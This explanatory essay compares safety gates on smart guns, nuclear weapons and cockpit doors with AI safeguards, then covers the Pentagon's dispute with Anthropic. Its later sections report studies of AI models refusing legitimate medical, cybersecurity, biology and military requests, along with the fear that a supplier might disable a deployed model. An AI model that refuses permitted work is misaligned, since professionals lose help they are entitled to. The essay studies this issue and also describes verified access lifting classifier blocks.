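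Little of the hardware was ready for such a test in 2005. The committee judged the skin and grip sensors to be at level 4 on a nine-level scale of readiness, meaning the parts worked together on a laboratory bench. It thought one finished design could cost about $30 million and take five to ten years to develop, compared with $3 million to $4 million for an ordinary new handgun. Public funding up to then totaled less than $12 million. Colt stopped work on its smart pistol in 2000. The National Academy of Engineering blames a lack of further funding and Hayes blames pressure from gun users and the National Rifle Association, though both may have contributed.

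New Jersey tried to create a market for smart guns with a 2002 law. Once the state's attorney general found that smart guns were on retail sale, dealers would have three years to stop selling any other kind of handgun. The law exempted police weapons and left a commission to decide whether smart guns were good enough for officers. This let opponents ask why homeowners should trust their lives to a lock that the police did not yet have to use.

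The mandate also made the first sale of a smart gun a threat to anyone who wanted an ordinary one. In 2014, dealers in California and Maryland backed away from selling the Armatix iP1, a pistol that worked with a wrist-worn transponder and a PIN, after gun owners protested that a sale could start the countdown to New Jersey's ban on ordinary guns. The countdown never began, and in 2019 the state replaced the ban with a milder requirement that dealers stock at least one approved smart gun once such a model existed. Hayes had listed the iP1 as commercially available in 2016, but NSSF's 2021 fact sheet still describes the technology as being at the prototype stage.

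### Always and never

Nuclear weapons pose a harder version of the officer's problem. They should always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never work otherwise. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this conflict the always/never dilemma. A false rejection leaves a crew unable to fire after a valid order, and a false acceptance lets a weapon go off without one. Deterrence depends on convincing an enemy that crews will be able to fire on a valid order, even after a surprise attack.

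Lewis and Tertrais also separate authority, the legal right to order a launch, from ability, the physical means to carry one out. Around 1960, some foreign pilots had the ability. American inspectors visiting a NATO airfield in Germany found an aircraft ready for take-off with live nuclear bombs and a German pilot in the cockpit. One 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine guarded it. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in a security engineering textbook, the sentry told the inspectors he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist in the party, told him to shoot the bomb.

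Agnew favoured a coded lock inside the weapon, later known as a permissive action link or PAL. He demonstrated an early version to a congressional committee. Two custodians connected a portable decoder to the weapon by cable, and each knew only two of the code's four digits. After they entered the code, a motorised switch took between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes to complete the arming circuit. Engineers placed the switch deep inside the weapon, so that a thief would have to take it apart to bypass the switch.

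Later models accepted six or twelve digits and could recognise several codes, so that one message could unlock a chosen group of weapons. Some also disabled the weapon after too many wrong entries, and only the factory could then restore it. That feature stops a thief from guessing the code, but it would also disable the weapon if a frightened crew repeatedly mistyped a valid one. The weapons laboratories found that people could not reliably use passwords longer than twelve digits in battlefield conditions, which limited how strong a code could be.

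### How the US military came to accept the locks

The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines all opposed the idea, as did the general commanding NATO's forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, argued that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. They thought the weapons in Europe were already safe enough for their purpose.

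The argument is sound for a single weapon. A lock adds a part that can break and a message the crew must wait for, and it can never make the weapon easier to fire. But the Department of Defense treats reliability, the chance that a weapon performs as designed, as a separate property from safety, which concerns how the weapon behaves when something goes wrong.

The State Department doubted that the Joint Chiefs had weighed the danger properly. It complained in *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961) that their paper left the impression that field units would use the weapons "when and how they see fit", without waiting for the President. It welcomed the idea of a lock, especially one that the President might one day open by remote control. The dispute was therefore about authority as well as engineering. A commander who thinks he should decide when to fire will see a lock as a pure loss, while a president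 will value it mainly because it takes that decision away from the commander.

President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) then committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands.

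This showed that the Joint Chiefs' argument had left out where the weapons could be based. An unlocked weapon might be quicker to fire, but the President would let only locked ones leave the United States. Sending some to forward bases made it harder for an enemy to destroy them all in one attack. The military came to see that locks let it scatter its weapons widely in a crisis without losing control of them. Locks could therefore make the whole force more ready, even though they made each weapon slightly less so.

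Installation was still slow. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy supported the locks but worried about putting them in every weapon before anyone had experience using them. The initial request was for $23.3 million. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August 1963 officials put off a decision about the Minuteman, the Air Force's main long-range missile, until they had a feasibility study. When two NATO members fought each other in 1974, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller weapons in Europe still had no PAL. Installing them took another two years. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks.

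The alternative to a lock was to trust people to check one another, which has had mixed results. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but the rules required three officers to agree and one, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. In 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six live nuclear missiles onto a bomber by mistake. *Nuclear Command and Control* lists five checks that should have caught the error. The schedule was out of date, two crews skipped or skimped on inspections, a control centre did not look up the serial numbers, and the navigator examined only the wing without live weapons. If five checkers each miss one error in ten and work independently, all five should miss only one in 100,000, but these checkers relied on each other and had drifted into using an informal checklist of their own.

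A lock also raises the question of who should keep the codes. Elliott (2005) points out in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* that if one headquarters holds them all, an enemy who destroys it may leave the arsenal useless. If junior officers hold them, a leak becomes more likely. Britain feared that its submarines would be unable to fire if its government were killed, so the officers on each submarine control the arming material, which is kept in safes on board with a letter from the Prime Minister on when to use the missiles. For many years, US Navy missiles likewise depended on keys, procedures and the cooperation of much of the crew, because messages may not reach a submerged boat. Both navies accepted a higher risk of misuse to avoid a lockout that nobody could reverse.

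### Eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile officer who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, made the best-known accusation about these locks. He said that from 1962 to 1977 the Air Force kept the missiles' unlock code at eight zeros because it feared a delayed launch more than an unauthorised one. If he was right, the locks were installed but did not restrain the crews.

When the House Armed Services Committee asked, the military said nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, as Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported. Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own technical manuals. The 1973 edition shows a panel with eight numbered dials and instructs crews to leave them at zero in normal conditions. Its launch checklist has the crew turn a switch beside the dials but has no step for entering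 a code, a step that the 1978 edition adds.

Blair's most persuasive document is an official history of the Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles. According to the passage he quotes, the command had to remove the enabling code from the launch centres in 1977 to end their ability to launch independently. From then on, the code would arrive with the launch order. This implies that the centres had previously held everything crews needed to launch.

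The rest is harder to settle. The 1973 instruction covers normal conditions, and Blair relies on the checklist and on his own and other veterans' memories for what happened during a launch sequence. The denial could be literally true if officials regarded the zeros as the dials' resting position and not as a code. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused PALs, which block the warhead, with the separate "use control systems" that guard a launch. Elliott repeats Blair's story as fact but notes that eight digits match none of the PAL types that public sources usually describe. So this may be the wrong story to tell about PALs, but the documents Blair quotes are good evidence that Minuteman crews needed no outside code to launch before 1977.

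The Strategic Air Command accepted a real lock in 1977 because the lock would help it save money. The command wanted to employ fewer launch officers, which meant more frequent shifts for those who remained. To make the shifts bearable, it proposed letting one officer sleep on duty, which according to Blair officers had already been doing for years. This would break the rule that two people must always watch each other, so the command needed a lock that worked without a second person watching.

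The new lock still needs upkeep, which counts in the operator's sum from the previous section. The U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button* says that the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes. Crews have to visit the launch sites to change them, which can take up to 20 hours and needs extra guards, according to a sergeant quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The savings on crews helped to pay for this upkeep.

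### Why nobody can recall a missile

All these gates act before launch. A missile on a test flight carries explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if it strays, but deployed American missiles carry no such device. The usual explanation is the "always" half of the dilemma. An enemy who stole or worked out the destruct signal could destroy retaliatory missiles in flight, and even the suspicion that an enemy had the signal could weaken deterrence.

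The physicist Sherman Frankel nonetheless argued in 1990 that deployed missiles should have a destruct system, protected by secure codes, to stop an accidental or unauthorised launch from becoming a war. Separate codes for each missile would limit the damage from a single leak, but they would not help if the enemy got into the headquarters that stored them all, which is another example of the shared-cause problem. Like the power company's stop, the device would mainly protect outsiders, in this case people in another country, while a false stop would hurt the missile's owner. The owner would still gain something, because an accidental strike would probably bring retaliation on its own cities.

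### The Germanwings door

After hijackers took over four airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit cockpit doors that an attacker could not break down. But a locked door could also stop anyone from reaching pilots who faint or fall ill. The Airbus A320's designers addressed both risks with a keypad in the cabin and a switch in the cockpit.

In normal use, a crew member presses a key on the keypad, a buzzer sounds in the cockpit, and a pilot moves a switch to unlock the cockpit door. If no one responds, the crew member can enter an emergency code. The buzzer then sounds for 15 seconds before the door unlocks for five seconds. Because a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code, a pilot can move the switch to "lock", which cancels the request and disables the keypad for five minutes. If the electrical supply fails, the door unlocks.

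The emergency code lets people outside override the lock, and the switch lets the person inside cancel that override. The arrangement assumes that whoever is conscious and in the cockpit can be trusted.

On 24 March 2015, Germanwings flight 9525 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. The French accident investigators, the BEA, used the flight recorders to reconstruct the last minutes in their 2016 final report. Times are in UTC, an hour behind local time.

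| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:30:08 | The captain tells the co-pilot that he is leaving the cockpit |
| 09:30:24 | The cockpit door opens and, three seconds later, closes |
| 09:30:53 | The co-pilot changes the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet |
| 09:34:31 | The buzzer sounds for one second: someone is asking to come in |
| 09:35 to 09:39 | The cabin calls on the internal telephone four times, and someone knocks on the door |
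| 09:37:13 | A muffled voice asks for the door to be opened |
| 09:39:30 to 09:40:28 | Someone strikes the door violently |
| 09:41:06 | The aircraft hits the mountain |

The door worked as its designers intended, holding against blows and letting the person inside refuse entry to anyone outside. The emergency code could not have opened it as long as the co-pilot kept using the switch, and two uses would have covered the six and a half minutes between the first buzz and the impact. The captain had every right to enter and was locked out even though no part had failed, so a reliability test of the door would not have predicted the lockout.

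A code that nobody could cancel would have let the captain back in, but it would also have weakened the door against a hijacker who forced him to reveal it. The BEA's recommendations dealt with pilots' mental health, medical confidentiality and the loss of income that discourages pilots from reporting illness, and did not include a new lock. Within days of the crash, Europe's aviation regulator advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times, the same idea as the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. It later let airlines decide, and the Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, dropped the practice in 2017. A second person can open the door for a captain, but the practice also means opening the door more often and letting more people into the cockpit.

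### Who paid for the failures and what won acceptance

| Gate | Who suffers if it keeps out the right person | Who suffers if it lets in the wrong one | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police smart gun | The officer and anyone she is protecting | The officer and bystanders | Police remained wary |
| Lock on a nuclear weapon | The military mission and the country relying on deterrence | Potentially millions of people in several countries | Accepted after a presidential order, and as it made other things possible |
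| Cockpit door | Everyone on board | Everyone on board, and people on the ground | Required by law and kept after the Germanwings crash |

The police officer carries most of the risk from both a lockout and unauthorised use of her gun, so her judgement deserves considerable weight. She may misjudge how likely each failure is, but she has little reason to ignore either. The Joint Chiefs, by contrast, answered for the mission that a lockout would have wrecked, while an unauthorised explosion would have killed mostly people outside their command. It makes sense that the pressure for locks came from a president, who had to answer for both kinds of failure.

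In both successful cases, acceptance depended on more than better reliability. Kennedy's halt made the lock a condition of sending weapons abroad, and the 1977 lock allowed the Air Force to run its missiles with fewer people. Pilots accepted the cockpit door partly because they controlled it from inside. By contrast, New Jersey's law offered gun owners nothing in return for the lock and threatened to take away the guns they already trusted.

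The comparison with AI is closest for gates that check identity, such as a login that keeps a doctor out of a hospital system, and weaker for gates that judge the purpose of a request. A permissive action link (PAL) on a nuclear weapon compares the digits entered with a stored code, and the right digits always open it. A classifier has to estimate from text whether a question about a toxin comes from a poisoner or from a doctor treating a patient, so an honest user can do everything correctly and still be refused.

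AI developers can also change a hosted model's gate overnight, so the operator's own tests may soon be out of date. Gunmakers never had that power, and an officer who fires a thousand rounds through a smart gun can expect it to behave much the same the next day. A faulty update can shut out every customer at once, whereas a faulty gun lock usually disarms one officer.

AI gates have some advantages over gun locks. An operator can replay thousands of old emergency requests through an AI gate before relying on it, whereas nobody can safely stage thousands of real gunfights to measure a lock's rejection rate. Many AI tasks also allow a few minutes to call a colleague or switch to another system, which an officer in a struggle does not have. When an AI task is just as urgent, police experience suggests that the operator will first ask how often the gate refuses the right person and what it does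 when it breaks.

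## AI access checks and refusals that block legitimate users

Suppose a security analyst at a hospital finds a suspicious program on a ward computer and asks a commercial AI model what the program does. The developer's systems check her account's permissions, and a classifier screens her request. The model may then answer or refuse, or the service may pass the request to a weaker model. An error at any of these steps can cause a false rejection, and the remedy depends on where the error occurred.

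### One request, step by step

The account check comes first. OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program are access programmes for security work that reduce refusals for approved customers. But according to OpenAI's overview of Daybreak, approval has no effect until an administrator enables it for particular users or projects, and in some products the user must then switch it on for each request. The analyst could hold a valid approval and still get the ordinary safeguards because a colleague set up the wrong project.

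According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers check every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models. They also screen everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a harmless question can fail because of an attachment. This is a problem for security analysts, whose attachments may well be malware.

What happens to a flagged request depends on its subject. Flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 5.5 go to the older Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. In Anthropic's own apps, a notice tells the user about the switch, and the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation. Opus 4.8 has safeguards too, so it may also refuse a security analyst's request. If someone tries to extract Opus 5.5's hidden reasoning, the service blocks the request outright.

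A hospital that connects its own software to the model gets no automatic transfer unless it has configured one. Without it, the service responds to a refused request with code 200, which normally means success, and a reason for stopping. Software that checks only the code could record the refusal as a finished job. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including biology requests. An operator can therefore be charged for a legitimate request that was blocked by mistake.

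Finally, the analyst can appeal. In an approval email, Anthropic (2026) directs verified customers to a form for reporting suspected false positives and promises that staff will review the specific block. OpenAI sends such cases to its support team, which asks for the exact error, the time and the request ID. These reviews may improve the gate later, but someone dealing with a spreading infection needs another tool within minutes.

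Users can appeal only the blocks they know about. Operators cannot count hidden false rejections either, because they look like poor answers. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with a hidden safeguard on requests about developing large language models. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the company's announcement that it would make the safeguard visible, but he wanted it to drop this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to get right because people can probe them, but it called its choice of a hidden one "the wrong tradeoff".

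### Classifier blocks and learned refusals

A classifier is separate from the model, so the developer can retune it or relax it for a verified account without changing the model. A learned refusal comes from the model's training, so if it blocks a legitimate user, the operator needs a different model or a retrained version of the same one. In April 2026, OpenAI produced such a version, GPT-5.4-Cyber, trained to be more permissive in security work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

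In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tried to count refusals by the model itself separately from blocks by classifiers or similar guardrails, which are much easier to change. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that they thought an AI model might treat as unsafe, and the researchers put them to 31 public models. They counted a refusal when a model declined for reasons of safety or policy, and recorded blank replies separately because these probably came from guardrails.

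Refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave written refusals to 33.5% of the questions and blank responses to another 12.8%. If an operator had persuaded Anthropic to remove the guardrail that caused the blanks, most of the refusals would have remained.

The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, and the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. Refusals were much rarer in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military benchmark, where no model refused more than 1.7% of questions and DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3%. But the few refusals tended to involve high-consequence questions, such as when troops may engage a target or how they must treat detainees.

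In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) used 2,390 prompts that student teams wrote while defending computer systems against professional attackers in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. All of this work was legitimate, so the researchers counted every refusal, and every vague answer that avoided practical details, as an error.

The overall refusal rate was 12.2%. It was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The rate reached 43.8% for securing a system's settings and 34.3% for malware analysis, the hospital analyst's task, but was zero for reading logs. All three models date from 2024, so the differences between tasks are probably a better guide to current models than the rates themselves.

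Models were more likely to refuse users who said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of prompts with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team", meaning the defenders, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat such claims as suspect because attackers make them too. An attacker can easily type a false claim, but a verified account gives the developer some evidence that a user's claim is true.

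### Error rates that developers have published

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports how often its classifiers flagged chemistry questions from two standard tests, counting every flag as a false positive. They flagged 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which is much harder. An expert might therefore be wrongly refused about 17 times as often as a student. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of resistance to attack, which the researchers took as a sign that the problem would shrink.

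Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that an update cut biology-related transfers to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing, but does not give a starting rate. The figure also covers all transfers, including those Anthropic still intends, such as requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. A hospital therefore cannot use it to work out what share of its legitimate questions will now fail.

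Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that the newest cybersecurity safeguards wrongly block 60% fewer requests. The number fell partly because Anthropic changed its policy and now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Customers benefit either way, but the figure overstates how much the classifiers have improved at telling attackers from defenders.

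OpenAI's overview of Daybreak lists "reduced refusals" by model but gives no figures. On its page about access for life scientists, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Neither source gives a refusal rate for the calculation in the second section, so an operator would have to measure one on its own past requests.

### Medical and biological questions

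Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave Fable 5 questions from eight medical tests. They counted a refusal whenever the service reported one or the reply contained one of a fixed set of phrases. Results for six of the tests were as follows:

| Test | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-disease diagnosis from a list of symptoms (RareBench) | 1,122 | 99.4% |
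| Images of tissue samples (PathVQA) | 171 | 41.5% |
| Questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| US medical licensing exam (MedQA) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| Specialist exams, text only (MedXpertQA) | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| Specialist exams with images (MedXpertQA MM) | 400 | 8.0% |

Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions on the text tests. Difficulty does not explain why Fable 5 refused more often. It did not correctly answer 258 licensing-exam questions, mostly because it refused, and all three other models got 215 of those right. When Fable 5 answered, it was right 96.6% of the time, though the questions it answered were not a random sample. Basic-science questions made up 92.3% of its refusals on that exam.

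The researchers resubmitted the refused rare-disease cases with more neutral wording, and Fable 5 refused 1,011 of 1,115 again. It refused 99.7% of one group, largely severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, but 48.8% of another. The cases it answered in the second group were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. The paper attributes these group rates to the original wording, but the numbers add up only for the repeat. A doctor could not have predicted which cases Fable 5 would refuse. It answered two of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and refused the third.

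A fallback model answered none of the 1,945 refused questions, which Okonkwo and colleagues regarded as inconsistent with Anthropic's description of the safeguard. The fallback probably didn't run because customers who connect their own software have to set it up themselves. The study took place before the August update and after the introduction of a new classifier, which HLTH (2026) links to a temporary suspension of the model in June, so the same test could give much lower refusal rates today.

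Other suppliers' models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models open-ended medical questions in nine languages and counted a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly declined to answer and contained no useful information. Overall refusal rates ranged from zero for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.44% for GPT-4o, whose refusals were mostly in Swahili and Zulu.

Research biologists face more obstacles. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models refused more than half of a set of prompts written as legitimate research requests. Across all models and risk levels, the refusal rate was 30.2% counting direct and indirect refusals and 47.3% counting partial answers too, so the definition of refusal alone can change a published rate by half.

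A gate may have a low false-rejection rate only because it stops nothing. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to screen biological sequences, some harmless and some coding for toxins. Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 37.6% of the harmless sequences and 82.8% of the toxins. Opus 4.8 declined 6.6% and 76.4%, so it would block far fewer legitimate users while being almost as cautious about toxins. Haiku 4.5 engaged with every sequence, but it also passed every toxin.

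### Access for verified users

Verified-access programmes let a developer relax restrictions for people it has checked while keeping them strict for everyone else. These programmes differ in who may apply and how long a decision takes.

| Programme | Who can apply | What approval unlocks | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults with a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key | Fewer refusals on some general models for defensive work, such as malware analysis | None stated |
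| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Models specialised for security, and fewer refusals for authorised attacks on one's own systems | None stated |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Its most capable models with fewer blocks | Target of seven business days |
| Anthropic's Red Team and Specialized Access | Organisations only; the US government takes part in reviews for Specialized Access | The same models, for a wider range of security work | Target of seven business days |

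Anthropic aims to send a decision or ask for more information within seven business days, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. Customers who reach its Mythos model through another company's cloud wait about five more business days after approval. The process can take over two weeks even if Anthropic meets its target, so the hospital would have to apply well before an attack.

Approval can unblock legitimate work. AppSec Santa (2026), a software security site, reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request to analyse a computer worm, then allowed it after the writer was verified. The writer considers this a sensible division of labour, in which a fast classifier that takes little compute stops everything that looks risky and a slower review then lets known defenders through.

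Verified users may still face standard safeguards on a developer's best model. OpenAI's flagship Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue, so a hospital with Blue access must choose between the stronger model and one that refuses less. A security firm with Anthropic's approval may use the model on its own systems but needs separate approval to use it on a hospital's. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses.

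Identity checks can also lock out legitimate users, even in the middle of an incident. A Daybreak user who loses every sign-in method and falls back on a recovery key must wait 48 hours before completing recovery. OpenAI removed access from some Blue accounts after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised but told those users to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access. Support staff cannot override a verification decision.

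### What blocked users do next

Individual accounts describe several responses to being blocked, but nobody appears to have published a count of how many users choose each one. Some apply for access. Helton, a security practitioner, reproduces an error message that invited him to apply in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, and Anthropic approved him a few days later. The security company Cycode announced its own acceptance as a selling point. These success stories are a biased sample, since applicants who were turned down have less reason to publicize it.

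Others complain or wait. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers over Fable 5's rerouting. Anthropic has since loosened some of its safeguards, but in August it said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research and drug development. A drug company could use the weaker fallback model, seek special access or wait for the next update.

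Switching to a less capable model can be the better choice. On the rare-disease test, Opus 4.8 put the correct diagnosis first in 27.4% of cases, while Fable 5 refused nearly all of them. A clinic working on such cases in July would have got more help from the older model, however well Fable 5 might have done without its gate. The message Helton received also suggested an older Claude model to users who kept getting refusals.

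Moving to an open-weight model removes the developer's online classifier but not the refusals that the model learned in training. EdgeRunner, the military supplier, built its own products on open-weight models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0% of the veterans' questions, and a military version that EdgeRunner trained from it refused 96.7%. EdgeRunner's version of Mistral Small, a French model, refused 33.8%. An operator who switches to avoid being blocked should test the replacement before cancelling the old contract.

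### The case for accepting false rejections

Developers defend strict gates by arguing that one false acceptance could do far more harm than many false rejections. Anthropic judges that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It also points out that legitimate and harmful requests can look alike. Researchers have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Skilled attackers know this and can present dangerous work as ordinary research.

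The company also argues that its broad gate made the model available sooner. It could have held Fable 5 back from every user for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Instead, it blocked nearly all biology at first, which served everyone else but left biologists with a weaker model. That trade is reasonable for most customers, but the inconvenience fell on biologists, who did not share the benefit.

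In a hypothetical example, a broad gate wrongly refuses 200,000 of a million legitimate biology questions, a narrow one wrongly refuses 30,000, and each refusal wastes $10 of the user's time. The broad gate therefore costs users $1.7 million more. If a biological attack would do $10 billion of damage, the broad gate is worth the extra cost when it lowers the chance of an attack by over 1.7 in 10,000 compared with the narrow gate.

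No experiment could detect a change this small, so the decision depends on judgement about attackers. The $10 assigned to a refusal matters just as much. That figure may be fair for a student, but it is far too low when a refusal delays a diagnosis. A fallback model reduces the harm because the doctor still gets an answer, though a less expert one.

OpenAI makes a similar case about the models it offers to verified users. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, it said it relies on identity checks and monitoring because reduced safeguards bring extra risk "whether from misuse or misalignment". Helton's experience gives some support to this caution, since he concluded after his approval that the limits remaining on his account were closer to a suggestion than a hard barrier. If so, much depends on approving the right people.

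Campbell and colleagues object that refusals mainly burden defenders, because attackers can use tools without safeguards. This objection is most persuasive when an unrestricted model is about as capable as the gated one. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else. If so, the gate withholds something valuable from attackers. But this is Anthropic's own assessment, and it will be a weaker reason to refuse doctors and biologists if unrestricted models catch up.

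## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over model restrictions

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use of its AI model, Claude. When Anthropic refused, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk and began removing Claude from its systems. Two federal courts then reviewed the decision under different laws and reached opposite results.

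### The contract and its two prohibitions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

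Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

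Both prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also thought that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. So the dispute was partly about who should judge whether a model is reliable enough for a task, its developer or the organisation that will use it.

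### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that wording, only the law would limit what the military did with a model, whereas Anthropic's terms could also forbid lawful uses.

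Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also warned that he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

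Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

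The formal decisions followed on 3 March under two separate laws, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The department's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Claude. But negotiations had continued, and on the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Remote disabling

Michael had set out the department's reasons two days earlier in a four-page memorandum. That memorandum and the government's later filings combined three fears about what might go wrong:

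- Remote disabling: Anthropic switches off or cripples a model that is already running on military systems. This would be a lockout imposed by the supplier.
- Refusal: the model stays exactly as delivered but declines a permitted task during an operation. This would be a false rejection.
- Later alteration: Anthropic delivers a new version with extra restrictions or hidden faults.

Each fear calls for a different remedy. Removing the supplier's access prevents the supplier from disabling the model remotely, but it does not remove refusals trained into the model.

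In his memorandum, Michael gave most weight to remote disabling. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He later cited a conversation in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. According to RedState, media reports that Anthropic placed in the appeal record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

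The government's record does not show what the executive was worried about. Judge Lin noted that Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the use. The episode gave officers a reason to ask whether Anthropic might interfere in future, but it is not an example of interference.

Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. They said that once the company hands the model over to the department or its main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users ask. Claude Gov contains a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

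The government produced no evidence against this account. By the time it asked Lin for a final judgment, it had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. Remote disabling is therefore the weakest of the three fears. But this reassurance depends on how the Pentagon receives the model. A hospital that uses Claude over the internet, on machines that Anthropic or a cloud company controls, could not rely on the same declarations.

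### Refusal during an operation

The fear of refusals has better support. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that, according to the appeal record, Claude refused government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. These are ordinary tasks for an intelligence analyst and need not involve either of the two prohibited uses. The article mentions the refusals just before it introduces Claude Gov, so some may have come from the commercial model.

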